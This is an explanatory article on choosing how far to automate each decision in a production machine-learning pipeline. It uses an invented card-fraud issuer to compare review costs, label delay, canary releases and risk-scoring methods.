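# How much of a production machine-learning pipeline to automate, and how automated failures spread

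## The steps of a production machine-learning pipeline and the degrees of automation

Machine learning makes software from examples instead of hand-written rules. A training program adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs fit past cases, and the model then produces outputs for new cases, such as the likely price of a house or the chance that a card payment is fraudulent. A model in a research project has to work only once, but a business needs its model to keep working as prices, customers and criminals change, so it retrains the model every month, week or day. The production pipeline is the repeated series of steps that turns new data into a model serving real users. Engineers call the work of building and running one MLOps, short for machine-learning operations.

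Every step in the pipeline involves decisions, such as whether this week's data are fit to use, or whether a new model is better than the one in service and should replace it. These decisions can be made by a person, by a program that follows fixed rules or, more recently, by an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step work, such as writing code or running jobs. Automating a decision saves labour and time, but it also removes a person who might have noticed a problem.

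Card-fraud screening is a good example to follow through the pipeline because its mistakes can be measured in euros and it often takes weeks to learn whether a payment was fraudulent.

### The steps in order

The pipeline begins with data collection. A card payment records only a few facts, including the card, merchant, amount and time. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) described a system much like the one their industrial partner runs, in which software adds the cardholder's history to each record, such as average spending, the number of payments that day and the location of the last purchase. Engineers call such inputs features. Software can do all of this unattended. The main weakness is that an outside source can change without warning, and *Automating the ML Pipeline*, a 2024 textbook chapter, recommends monitoring that detects when a supplier's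 feed goes down or changes format.

The data checks come next and act as a gate, a check that a dataset or model must pass before the next step may start. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide for engineers, says the pipeline should stop so that people can investigate if columns are missing or if unexpected columns or values appear. If the columns are in order but their statistics have changed a lot, the pipeline should retrain the model, because the world has probably changed. Engineers call this drift, a change over time in the data or in the relation the model has learned. The data might drift because cardholders spend more in December, and the relation might drift because thieves have started using small online purchases, once harmless, to test stolen card numbers. Google's rule is sensible, but a pipeline that followed it exactly would retrain on some faulty data. For example, a conversion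 error that doubles every amount shifts the statistics but leaves the columns intact.

Training also needs labels, the right answers for past cases. In some fields people label cases by hand, or experts write short rules that label them in bulk, at lower quality and far lower cost. In the fraud-detection system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues described, investigators phone the holders of the few most suspicious cards and record their answers. Every other payment stays unlabeled until the cardholder disputes it, or until enough time has passed, such as a month, for the system to count it as genuine by default. Label delay is the time between a prediction and learning whether it was right. The default rule is itself an automated decision, and it puts any fraud that the cardholder never noticed into the training data as a genuine payment. Sato, Wider and Windheuser (2019) also pointed out in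 *Continuous Delivery for Machine Learning* that if the model blocks a payment, the issuer never gets a true label for it.

Training is the easiest step to automate. The code may be two lines for a simple model or a dozen to configure a neural network, and a scheduler can start it at any time. But failures are easy to miss, because a bug in data preparation rarely crashes the program. According to *Automating the ML Pipeline*, it usually just makes the model less accurate.

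In the evaluation step, software scores the new model on labelled cases kept out of training and compares the result with that of the model in service. Google Cloud adds a comparison by segment, since a model can improve on average while getting worse for customers in one region. Sato and colleagues built a demonstration pipeline on an Ecuadorian grocer's sales data, with a gate that rejected any model whose error rate rose above 80%. They used this very loose threshold only to show the mechanism. They also wanted manual stages, where people review information about the model and decide whether it should proceed, because a model's overall quality is harder to reduce to a test.

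A release replaces the old model with the newly trained one, and engineers can do this in stages. In a shadow run, the new model scores live traffic but nobody uses its outputs, so the card issuer can see, without affecting customers, which payments the model would have blocked. In a canary release, the new model serves a small share of traffic before it serves the rest. If something goes wrong, a rollback returns the system to an earlier model, dataset or configuration. Amou Najafabadi, Haug and colleagues (2026), in *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment*, reviewed 103 web sources of practitioners' advice and found that teams typically start with shadow runs, which take less effort, and then move on to canary releases.

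After the release, monitoring tracks the model's inputs, its outputs and, once labels arrive, its errors. This is partly to guard against staleness, the loss of quality that builds up as a model ages without retraining. An alarm can alert a person, or it can trigger a rollback or retraining automatically. Retraining means fitting the model again on newer data, and the pipeline's steps then repeat. The trigger for retraining may be a person's request, a fixed schedule, the arrival of new data, a measured drop in quality or a marked shift in the inputs. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues reported that operators of fraud-detection systems usually update the model once a day, in the evening, when enough of the investigators' answers have come in.

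### A card issuer in figures

Costs and benefits are easier to compare with numbers, so this example uses an invented card issuer with made-up, round figures.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Card payments | 1,000,000 a day |
| Fraudulent payments | 0.2%, or 2,000 a day |
| Loss from each fraud that gets through | EUR 100 |
| Fraud that the model blocks | 70%, or 1,400 payments a day |
| Good payments that the model wrongly blocks | 0.5%, or 4,990 a day |
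| Cost of each wrongly blocked payment | EUR 5 |
| Label delay for fraud | 30 days |
| Retraining | Weekly, at EUR 2,000 a run |
| Staleness | Each day of model age adds EUR 40 to the daily loss |

A newly released model misses 600 frauds a day, which cost EUR 60,000, and wrongly blocks good payments at a cost of EUR 24,950, for a total daily loss of EUR 84,950. With no model, the issuer would lose EUR 200,000 a day. Nearly four in five of the 6,390 payments the model blocks each day are good, because fraud is rare and even a small error rate on good payments produces many errors. After a week without retraining, the daily loss rises by EUR 280 to EUR 85,230.

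The invented issuer is simpler than a real one. Its model blocks payments by itself, whereas the model that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied raised alerts for investigators to check on payments that the system had already authorised. Its fraud labels all arrive on day 30, while real ones arrive gradually. Its missed fraud comes to about EUR 22 million a year. The European Banking Authority, EBA (2025), and the European Central Bank put 2024 fraud losses at EUR 1.329 billion for cards from issuers in the European Economic Area. Their overall fraud rate of around 0.002% is not comparable with the issuer's 0.2%. The official rate is a share of value across all kinds of payment, including bank transfers, while the issuer's is a share of the number of card payments.

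### Degrees of automation

People often talk about automation as if it were a switch. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, treated it as a scale, which runs from no help at all, through advice, to unattended action:

1. The software offers no help, and a person decides and acts.
2. The software lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
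4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for that.
10. It decides and acts without reference to any person.

A release that waits for an engineer's approval is at level 5. A release that goes ahead at midnight unless someone objects is at level 6, and an automatic rollback that notifies the engineers afterwards is at level 7. Moving from level 5 to level 6 may only require changing a setting, but it means that if nobody is paying attention, the new model goes live instead of the old one staying in place.

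Parasuraman and colleagues also separated four functions that a system can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The card issuer could fully automate collecting the payment records and computing a new model's test scores, leave the release decision to an engineer, and let software install the model once the engineer has agreed. Whether that release counts as "automated" depends on which function is meant. They cautioned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had argued in 1983 that the work it leaves to people can become harder.

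Google Cloud's three MLOps levels describe how much of the pipeline is automated. At level 0, data scientists run every step themselves, usually in notebooks, and pass the finished model to engineers, who release a new version a couple of times a year. At level 1, a trigger starts an automated pipeline that checks the data, trains and checks the model, and puts it into service. People still test and deploy changes to the pipeline's code by hand. Level 2 also automates building and testing that code, so that a data scientist's new idea can reach users quickly. People still analyse the data before a new round of experiments, and they still analyse the model. Google Cloud also advises deploying new pipeline code to production by hand, after several successful trial runs.

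Practitioners in the review by Amou Najafabadi and colleagues advise manual work for small projects, where the team wants an easy start and the model rarely changes, and full automation for large systems that have to adapt often. Teams that do not experiment with many models can take a middle option, automating the pipeline and releasing models when new data come in while leaving the code mostly unchanged. This option is effectively Google's level 1.

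The advice is plausible, but the reviewers cite only a single source, out of 103, for both the manual and the middle course. They cite two others for the opposite view, that new projects should start with a fully automated pipeline. The sources mostly favor automation. Mature automated pipelines for building, testing and releasing are recommended in 53 sources, automatic rollback in nine, and human approval before a model reaches production in only six. These counts show what practitioners recommend, not what works, and the reviewers observed that most of the sources did not mention trade-offs.

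### Too much and too little

Over-automation means leaving a decision to software when the harm from its errors outweighs the human attention saved. Under-automation means having people make a decision when their delays and mistakes do more harm than the software's errors would.

As an example of under-automation, suppose the card issuer worked at Google's level 0 and retrained every 26 weeks. By the end of that period, the model's age would add more than EUR 7,000 to each day's loss, and total losses from staleness would reach about EUR 660,000. Weekly retraining over the same period would cost EUR 52,000, or less than EUR 80,000 including the small losses from staleness between runs.

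Suppose instead that the issuer over-automates, and every new model goes live as soon as it passes the tests, without human review. A data scientist adds an input, such as the merchant's refund history, that is complete in the stored records but mostly missing at the moment of payment. The gate tests the model on stored records, so the model passes. In service it blocks 50% of fraud instead of 70%, so 400 more frauds get through each day, at a daily cost of EUR 40,000. The number of blocked payments falls by about 6%, which is easy to mistake for a week with less fraud. The first labels that reveal the damage arrive after 30 days, when the issuer has already lost an extra EUR 1.2 million to a harmful release, meaning one that passes the automatic checks and then does damage. An engineer who compared an hour of live inputs with the training data would probably have spotted the gap. An automatic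 comparison would have found it too if anyone had thought to write one, so the reason to keep a person at this gate is to catch faults that nobody anticipated.

Both mistakes can occur in one pipeline. The same issuer might have engineers copy data files by hand every Monday but let the release run unattended, even though a mistake there would do much more harm. Picking one level of automation for the whole pipeline would not help it much. It would do better to score each decision separately, on criteria such as how soon a mistake would be noticed.

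## Listing the decisions in a pipeline and scoring each one

To score its decisions separately, the card issuer first needs a list of them. An engineer can make one by following a week's data through the pipeline and writing down every point where the run could go more than one way, who or what chooses now, and what happens if nobody does. The list would include at least these decisions:

- accept or reject today's batch of payment records
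- count payments that nobody has disputed as genuine
- start retraining
- release the new model
- roll back to an earlier model
- change the evaluation, such as the test data or the pass mark

An entry that covers both cheap and expensive mistakes needs to be split. For example, "releasing a model" can mean starting a canary release on 1% of payments or extending the model to all of them. If the model were as bad as the one that lacked refund histories, the canary release would cost about EUR 400 a day and the full release about EUR 40,000. The issuer could automate the canary release and keep a person to decide on the full one. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) called "should the tester be autonomous?" the wrong question in software security for the same reason, since letting software attack an isolated copy of a system is a different decision from letting it attack the live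 one.

Changes to the evaluation are easy to leave off the list because they are rare and may be one-line edits, but each one affects every later release.

### Eight criteria and where to read them

| Criterion | Definition | Unit | Where to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of error | Cost of a wrong decision while it stands | EUR per day | Past incidents, current loss figures |
| Reversibility | Time needed to undo the decision, and share of the damage that undoing it repairs | Minutes, percent | Timed rollback drills |
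| Time for review | Time available divided by the time a competent reviewer needs | Ratio | Pipeline schedule, review log |
| Independent check | Whether a check exists that has different blind spots from the work it checks | Coincident-failure ratio | Tests with planted faults |
| Frequency | How often the decision comes up | Times per week | Scheduler log |
| Label delay | Time between a prediction and learning whether it was right | Days | Timestamps on predictions and labels |
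| Dependent systems | Systems that use the result | Count | Access logs |
| Exposure to manipulation | Share of the inputs that outsiders can create or alter | Percent | List of data sources and write permissions |

Reversibility is easy to overrate. Rolling back a release takes minutes, but somebody has to notice the problem first. In the refund-history example, noticing it took 30 days, and no rollback would have recovered the EUR 1.2 million. Teams should therefore consider reversibility together with label delay.

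The independent check is the hardest criterion to measure. Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio is the share of the pipeline's own faults that a check misses, divided by the share it misses of faults that someone else planted. A ratio of 1 means the check and the pipeline fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together. Suppose one new model in 20 is faulty, and the issuer's gate misses 10% of planted faults but 30% of the pipeline's own, a ratio of 3. Assuming independence, the issuer would expect one harmful release in 200, or about one every four years with weekly releases. It would actually get three in that time. The refund-history fault got through this way because training and the gate both relied on stored records.

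Review logs can supply some of the other figures. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for human approval in workflows that use language models, includes one log of why the workflow brought in a person and another of what reviewers changed. The second log measures how often reviewers disagree with the software, but not how often the reviewers are right.

### Three of the issuer's decisions

The next table applies the criteria to three decisions. It assumes that a rollback takes ten minutes, that an engineer needs an hour to respond to a night alarm and two hours to review a release, and that three other systems use the model's scores. These figures are also made up. The rollback restores last week's model when a program finds that many live inputs are missing.

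| Criterion | Roll back | Release to all payments | Change the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of error | EUR 280 a day | EUR 40,000 a day | EUR 40,000 a day whenever a faulty model passes |
| Reversibility | 10 minutes | 10 minutes once noticed, but the losses remain | Minutes, plus retesting every model released since |
| Time for review | About 0.2 | 12 | No deadline |
| Independent check | A simple count of missing inputs | Weak, because the gate uses stored records | None, because the evaluation is the check |
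| Frequency | A few times a year | Weekly | A few times a year |
| Label delay | 30 days, but the alarm needs no labels | 30 days | 30 days |
| Dependent systems | 3 | 3 | 3, through every later release |
| Exposure to manipulation | Thieves could trigger the alarm with odd payments | Thieves create some of the training data | Only people and agents with write access |

The issuer should let software roll back the model and tell the engineers afterwards. An unnecessary rollback costs little, since last week's model is only seven days staler. During a real fault, ten minutes of delay costs as much as a whole day on the older model, and an engineer needs an hour to act, which gives the ratio of about 0.2. A person should approve each release, because a mistake could go unnoticed for a month and delaying a release by a day costs EUR 280, which leaves time for a two-hour review. A named person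 should decide on any change to the evaluation, because such changes are rare, have no deadline and weaken the main protection against every other mistake.

### Ghanem's five properties

Ghanem reached similar answers with a rule for security work. It uses five properties of an action: the harm if it is wrong, its reversibility, the time available for review, the existence of an independent check, and exposure to an adversary. The rule sets the most autonomy that software may have:

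- Software may act alone if the action is easy to undo, does little harm if wrong, has a strong independent check and offers an adversary little influence.
- Software may act within limits that a person has set in advance, subject to a veto, if the action misses only one of those four conditions. It may also do so if there is no time for review and the action is either easy to undo or easy to verify.
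- A person must approve each action that could do serious harm or is hard to undo, provided there is time for an informed review.
- Software may only advise if no good independent check exists and the action is either very harmful when wrong or open to an adversary.
- The person accountable for the system always decides on some matters, including changes to the specification, switching off a control, and retraining or replacing a model.

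Ghanem called reversibility the most important property because it "converts an error into a cost". The rule doesn't fully reflect that ranking, because an urgent action that is hard to undo may still run by itself if a good check exists. The conditions also overlap. If an action could do serious harm but meets the other three conditions for full autonomy, and there is time for review, it qualifies both for autonomy within limits and for case-by-case approval. Ghanem let each organisation define "high" and "low".

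Retraining is the awkward case for the card issuer. Ghanem's examples include retraining a detection model on newly collected data, which needs the owner's sign-off and then a person's approval, because an attacker may have planted some of the data. That danger is real in fraud detection, but weekly retraining would require 52 sign-offs a year, and the daily updates that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues described would require 365. People who sign that often may stop checking what they approve. Read literally, the rule would also cover rollbacks, since they replace a model too, but Ghanem elsewhere treats automatic rollback as a safeguard that makes other automatic actions acceptable.

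Ghanem ran no new experiment but cited one in which coding agents wrote 48 versions of the same program, and many failed on the same inputs. This result is a good reason to measure independence, but it does not test the rule. Ghanem also proposed four hypotheses and described what would refute them. The most relevant here is that, when volume is high, checking a sample of bounded automatic actions catches more errors than approving every action. Nobody has yet compared teams that follow the rule with teams that don't.

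### The gates of "When Not to Automate"

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) addresses a different concern, that companies automate jobs to save money and lose things whose value they never counted. Its authors work at the AI lab of the bank Santander. Their protocol puts a job or task through five gates in order and stops at the first failure.

Automation must first save at least 15% of the cost, or the person stays. Four risk scores follow, each from 0 to 1 and each with a limit of 0.70. A high score for lost know-how or lost resilience keeps the person in the job. A high score for regulatory exposure means that AI does the work under human supervision, and a high score for damaged trust means that AI assists while a person decides. A task that clears every gate then gets a composite score:

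composite = 0.30 × know-how + 0.25 × resilience + 0.30 × regulation + 0.15 × trust

A task also gets human supervision if its composite score is 0.60 or more. This rule covers a task that scores 0.65 on all four risks and so narrowly passes each gate.

The scores come from a form with 40 fields, of which 29 feed the gates. The rest describe the task or add context. Language models may help to split a process into tasks and explain the result, but they take no part in the scoring. Here is how the issuer might fill in the form for its release review:

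| Risk | Answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how | Expert judgement 4 out of 5, documentation 3 out of 5, 20% exceptions, 5 years' experience, 6 months' training, few people know the work, 3 dependent tasks, critical errors | 0.57 |
| Resilience | Manual fallback exists, work can wait 48 hours, reviewer catches new threats, 10% of cases escalated, 3 dependent systems | 0.20 |
| Regulation | Affects customers, sensitive data, no credit decision, 2 audit bodies, no legal duty of human review, no past sanctions, Germany, EUR 50,000 to bring people back | 0.30 |
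| Trust | No customer contact, brand impact 3 out of 5, not publicly visible, morale impact 2 out of 5, 5 employees | 0.17 |

If software is at least 15% cheaper than the engineer, the task passes every gate. Its composite score is 0.33, and the protocol recommends automating it and reviewing that decision every quarter. Ghanem's rule recommends against automating it.

The main reason is that the two proposals use reversibility differently. Ghanem considers whether someone can undo the action, while Rodríguez Arias and colleagues consider whether the company can undo the automation, by rebuilding lost skills or paying to bring people back. Their form gives little weight to the harm from a single mistake, since changing the error impact from "low" to "critical" raises the composite by less than 0.05. Neither proposal scores label delay, which caused most of the damage in the refund-history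 example. However, the Santander protocol is meant for whole jobs such as invoice entry, so a pipeline team would be using it beyond its intended purpose.

The formula for resilience risk also seems backwards, because it lowers the risk of automating a job if the person now doing it catches new kinds of threat, which is a good reason to keep that person. In the paper's example, incident triage scores 0.82 and stays with people. The formula gives that score for a triage job with no fallback, one hour of tolerable downtime, five dependent systems, 5% of cases escalated and no detection of new threats. If the same staff did catch new threats, the score would fall to 0.65 and the job would pass that gate.

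The protocol includes a useful check on the whole process, which a team scoring one decision at a time could overlook. It gives a warning when software handles at least 80% of the working time in a process, unless the law requires a person somewhere in it. The exception is odd because a person the company chooses to keep there may be just as able to catch a fault.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues offered four invented job profiles as evidence for their protocol. It would automate invoice entry, keep people in incident triage and senior architecture review, and give an AI assistant to coaches who work with managers. The researchers used the same profiles to set the composite limit of 0.60, so the profiles can't be used to test that limit. The three results that depend on a failed gate would stay the same if the gate's limit were raised by 14%, but this stability doesn't show that they are right.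 A comparison with past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet, and no one has measured whether two analysts would fill in the form the same way.

### How scores mislead

Engineers in many industries rank risks with failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. They list the ways a process can fail, rate each for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10, and multiply the ratings. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) objected that such ratings only put failures in order. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning.

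Multiplying the scores can also reverse the true order. In Krisper's example, a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, which multiply to 6. A plane that leaks 100 litres every six months scores 4 for impact and 1 for frequency, which multiply to 4. The car ranks higher, even though it leaks only 26 litres a year and the plane leaks 200. Krisper put the car's leak at about 100 litres a year, so the ranking is further from the truth than the paper suggests.

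The same thing could happen to the card issuer. Suppose it rates a loss of EUR 1,000 to 10,000 as 2 and anything above EUR 100,000 as 4, and rates yearly events as 1 and weekly ones as 3. A data fault that costs EUR 2,000 every week scores 6, while a harmful release that costs EUR 1.2 million once a year scores 4. The issuer would work on the data fault first, even though it costs EUR 104,000 a year and the release costs EUR 1.2 million.

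Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that tables of frequency and severity ratings can do worse than random choice when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Pipelines probably fit that description, since small data faults are common and disastrous releases are rare. The ratings are also unreliable. An FMEA of proton therapy for cancer, *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026), cited a study in which the products of experienced assessors' ratings differed by a factor of ten.

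A team can also choose the weights to get the answer it wants. For example, a task that scores 0.65 for know-how, 0.55 for resilience, 0.65 for regulation and 0.50 for trust has a composite just over 0.60 under the Santander weights, so a person must supervise it. Moving 0.05 of the weight from know-how to trust lowers the composite to 0.595, and supervision is no longer required. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues admitted that adjustable settings let a company "ratify cost-driven outcomes under procedural cover". They want a dated signature on every change, which would show who changed the weights but not whether the weights were reasonable to begin with.

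### Sorting the clear cases

Defenders of scoring argue that it sorts the clear cases with little effort and leaves the doubtful ones for calculation. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer, which is the condition Cox warned about, but the matrix still ranked the real infections sensibly. Epstein-Barr virus, which it rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, and no infection rated low was above 3. The researchers had to generate extra data points to produce a wrong ranking. They concluded that scores should inform decisions but not determine them. However, twelve infections are a small test, and the "low" group still covered a thousandfold range of risk.

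Emert and colleagues accepted that their risk scores are not real quantities, but argued that a team can still use them to compare checks on the same process if it scores every check the same way. By their scores, checks based on machine logs reduced risk by 40.3%, physical measurements by 34.7% and a second dose calculation by 8.5%. Assessors differ so much that the gap between 40.3% and 34.7% means little. The low figure for the second calculation is more believable, although Emert and colleagues still considered that check essential for some errors.

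Cox questioned even the use of matrices for sorting. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quoted, Cox wrote that the assumption that they help to screen out lesser problems "is not necessarily justified". This is a fair objection to adding or multiplying ratings, but it is much weaker when every criterion ranks the decisions in the same order, because no choice of weights can then change that order. For example, invoice entry's highest risk score is 0.23, so no weighted average of its scores could reach 0.60.

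Scores that agree can still be wrong if the list of criteria is incomplete. The issuer's form left out label delay, and none of the release review's scores was above 0.57, so no change to the composite's weights would have kept the engineer. It is safer to keep each criterion in its own unit, automate or refuse where all the criteria agree, and calculate the expected cost where they conflict.

Teams also need to know when to call in a person, but published research offers little help. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies, many of which acknowledge the need for human review, but fewer explain how to assign it or fit it into the work. It is still unclear when a person should step in, which cases should come first, who should review them and how to settle disagreements. Principles such as human oversight do not specify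 "what conditions should trigger intervention". Badly tuned monitors also raise so many alarms that some teams ignore them or switch them off. The review's two screeners often disagreed about which studies to include, so another team might have chosen a different set, but the two 2026 proposals leave the same gap in guidance on human review.

*Guarded Commits* gives one of the few explicit rules, for a translation workflow. Software may skip human review only if the passage is short, the glossary and structure checks pass, and someone has already classed the source as low-risk. A good result on one condition can't make up for a bad result on another. The card issuer could write a similar rule for releases. A new model would skip review only if its code and inputs had not changed, it had passed every automatic check, and the number of payments it blocked in a shadow run was within 2% of the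 current model's. The refund-history model would have failed two of these conditions, because it had a new input and would have blocked about 6% fewer of the same payments.

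## Calculating whether a human check is worth its cost

When the criteria conflict, a team can compare the cost of a check with the loss it prevents. Take the review of a new model before release. Let p be the chance that the release is harmful and L the loss if it goes live. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L per release. The reviewer's catch rate, r, is the share of harmful releases that the reviewer stops, so a review lowers the expected loss to p × (1 − r) × L. In return, the team pays c for the reviewer's labour and d for the delay. The review is worth having when the saving exceeds the cost:

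p × r × L > c + d

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derived nearly the same condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements, but left out the cost of delay. Lonkar pointed out that a check that costs more than the loss it could prevent isn't worth making, however doubtful the software's answer is.

### The card issuer's sums

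Suppose 2% of new models wrongly block 2.5% of good payments instead of 0.5%, and a reviewer catches half of these models before release. If one is released, customers complain and the team withdraws it after a day. By then it has blocked almost 20,000 extra payments at EUR 5 each, a loss of about EUR 100,000. The review therefore prevents an expected loss of EUR 1,000 per release. It costs EUR 680, made up of EUR 400 for labour and EUR 280 for keeping a week-old model in service for another day, so it is worth doing. It would still be worth doing if the reviewer also rejected 5% of the good models, since each wrong rejection keeps the old model in service for another week and this adds about EUR 100 to the average cost of a review.

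A canary release on 1% of payments, stopped after two hours if too many are blocked, would cut the loss to about EUR 83. The review would then cost more than it saves, even if every release had the fault. In two hours the canary handles about 830 payments, of which the old model would block about five and the faulty one about 22. A program can detect that difference, but subtler faults need a longer canary.

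The canary won't detect a model that blocks 60% of fraud instead of 70%. Two hours of canary traffic contain one or two frauds, and the issuer needs a month to learn which payments were fraudulent. In those 30 days the model lets through 200 extra frauds a day, at a total cost of EUR 600,000. Even if only 0.5% of releases have this fault and the reviewer catches 40% of them, each review prevents an expected loss of EUR 1,200.

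| Fault | p | r | L | Expected loss prevented | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra wrongful blocks, noticed after a day | 2% | 50% | EUR 100,000 | EUR 1,000 | EUR 680 |
| Extra wrongful blocks, canary stopped after two hours | 2% | 50% | EUR 83 | Under EUR 1 | EUR 680 |
| Extra missed fraud, noticed after 30 days | 0.5% | 40% | EUR 600,000 | EUR 1,200 | EUR 680 |

One review can look for several faults, so the team should add up the losses it prevents and count its cost once. With the canary in place, nearly all the benefit comes from catching missed fraud, so the reviewer should spend the two hours looking for it.

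The catch rate is the easiest figure to overestimate, and teams that haven't measured it with planted faults are guessing. *Streamlining change approval*, a guide from DORA, a research programme on software delivery, reports no evidence that formal approval by outsiders was associated with fewer failed changes, though it was associated with slower delivery. Slow approval also leads teams to release changes in larger batches, which probably makes each release riskier, so a check with a low r and a high d can also raise p. These are associations, and some companies may have added approval boards because their changes kept failing. DORA recommends review by colleagues during development, backed by automatic tests.

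### Checking everything, nothing or a share

Factories have used a simpler version of the rule for decades. The statistician W. Edwards Deming advised them to inspect every incoming part if the share of bad parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad one, and otherwise to inspect none. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005) gives an example from Deming's book in which a television maker paid $0.30 to test a circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing would pay only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. The actual share was 0.015%, but the company tested every circuit and wasted about $18 on each set.

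Deming's version assumes that inspection catches every fault and that the fault rate is steady. He hoped that factories would improve until they could stop inspecting, but in 1985 Papadakis, who worked in inspection technology, described several that never improved enough and had to keep checking every part.

A pipeline's fault rate usually varies from release to release, because some releases only refresh the data while others add new inputs. Suppose one release in 16 adds an input and has a 5% chance of missing more fraud, while the rest have a 0.2% chance. The average is still 0.5%, so reviewing every release appears worth the cost. But a review prevents an expected loss of EUR 12,000 on a release with a new input and only EUR 480 on a routine one. The issuer should review only the releases that add an input, which removes 15 reviews out of 16.

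Checking a random share can also make sense if unreviewed errors make one another worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an AI agent that takes a share a of its actions without review. With review cost k and harm h per unreviewed action, the expected cost per action is

(1 − a) × k + a × h × (1 + βa)

where β measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed work. If β is zero, the cheapest policy is all or nothing, as Deming found. If β is positive and h is less than k, the cheapest unreviewed share is (k − h) / (2βh), or 100% if the formula gives more than that. In one example, harm is a third of the review cost and the best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. That result requires a β of about 1.3, and a team would have to estimate its own.

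### How much evidence it takes to remove a check

Without a canary, the review for wrongful blocks breaks even when 1.36% of releases have the fault. To drop the review, the issuer would need to show that the true rate is lower, which takes more than a short run of good releases.

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave the rule for samples of more than 30 and urged surgeons to remember it when they read of an operation with no complications.

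The issuer needs about 221 clean releases for 3/n to fall to 1.36%, which takes more than four years at one release a week. The exact formula, which Lonkar also gives, requires 219. A release counts as clean only if it had no fault when it reached the reviewer, so any faulty model the reviewer stopped counts as a failure.

The issuer might not get 221 clean releases in a row even if its pipeline is good enough. The chance would be only about 33% if the true fault rate were 0.5%, which is well below break-even, and about 80% if it were 0.1%. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) makes the same point about automating individual tasks, where software whose error rate is far below the limit is much easier to certify than software that barely meets it. If one release failed, the issuer would need about 349 releases instead of 221. For missed fraud the break-even rate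 is 0.28%, and proving that the pipeline is below it would take about 1,060 clean releases, or 20 years.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the releases share code, data sources and tests, so they aren't independent. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied how much of the grading of AI agents' work software could take over. Many agents had attempted the same tasks, and they tended to succeed or fail together. On one set of web tasks, a standard calculation that treated every attempt as independent certified that software could grade 98% of the attempts. When the researchers resampled whole tasks, the error rate exceeded the agreed limit in 17.5% of samples, although the certification was meant to keep this to at most 5%. On another set, 520 attempts at 13 tasks held about as much information as 30 independent ones. The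 standard calculation passed this resampling test on less clustered sets.

The same correction would raise the card issuer's upper bound from 1.36% to about 8% if the 52 releases in a year share the same code and their outcomes have a correlation of just 0.1. The 221 clean releases would then provide as much evidence as about 36 independent ones.

Reducing L is quicker. The canary limited the loss from wrongful blocks within two hours. For missed fraud, the issuer could keep the old model running in shadow after each release and phone some of the cardholders whose payments only the old model would have blocked. If this revealed the fault in three days, the loss would fall from EUR 600,000 to EUR 60,000. The review would then prevent an expected loss of EUR 120, and the issuer could drop it without waiting 20 years, provided the phone calls cost less than the review. Any method that finds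 the fault within 16 days is fast enough.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

A pipeline also makes many small decisions, such as whether to block each payment, and nobody can review a million payments a day. Selective automation is a compromise in which software acts alone when its confidence is above a threshold and sends the other cases to people.

The expected-cost rule gives a starting point for the threshold. Suppose an analyst's check costs EUR 4 and catches 80% of frauds. A EUR 100 payment is then worth checking if its chance of fraud is above 5%, and a EUR 1,000 payment if its chance is above 0.5%. A single threshold would therefore waste analysts' time on small payments or miss large ones worth checking.

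Lonkar added two constraints. The rate of serious errors among the cases the software accepts must stay below a limit, and the team should compare that limit with the upper confidence bound on the error rate, not just the observed rate. The number of cases sent to people must also fit the reviewers' capacity. If no threshold meets both constraints, the software isn't ready to act alone, and the team shouldn't loosen the constraints after seeing the test results.

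Overall accuracy is the average of the software's accuracy and the reviewers' accuracy, weighted by the share of cases each handles. Suppose software handles 70% of cases and gets 90% of them right, and people get 95% of the rest right. Together they get 91.5% right. If the target is 90%, people need to get only 90% of their cases right. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, recommend reporting this minimum so that a company knows how good its reviewers must be for the policy to work. Reviewers get the harder cases, so their accuracy on ordinary ones may be a poor guide to whether they will meet it.

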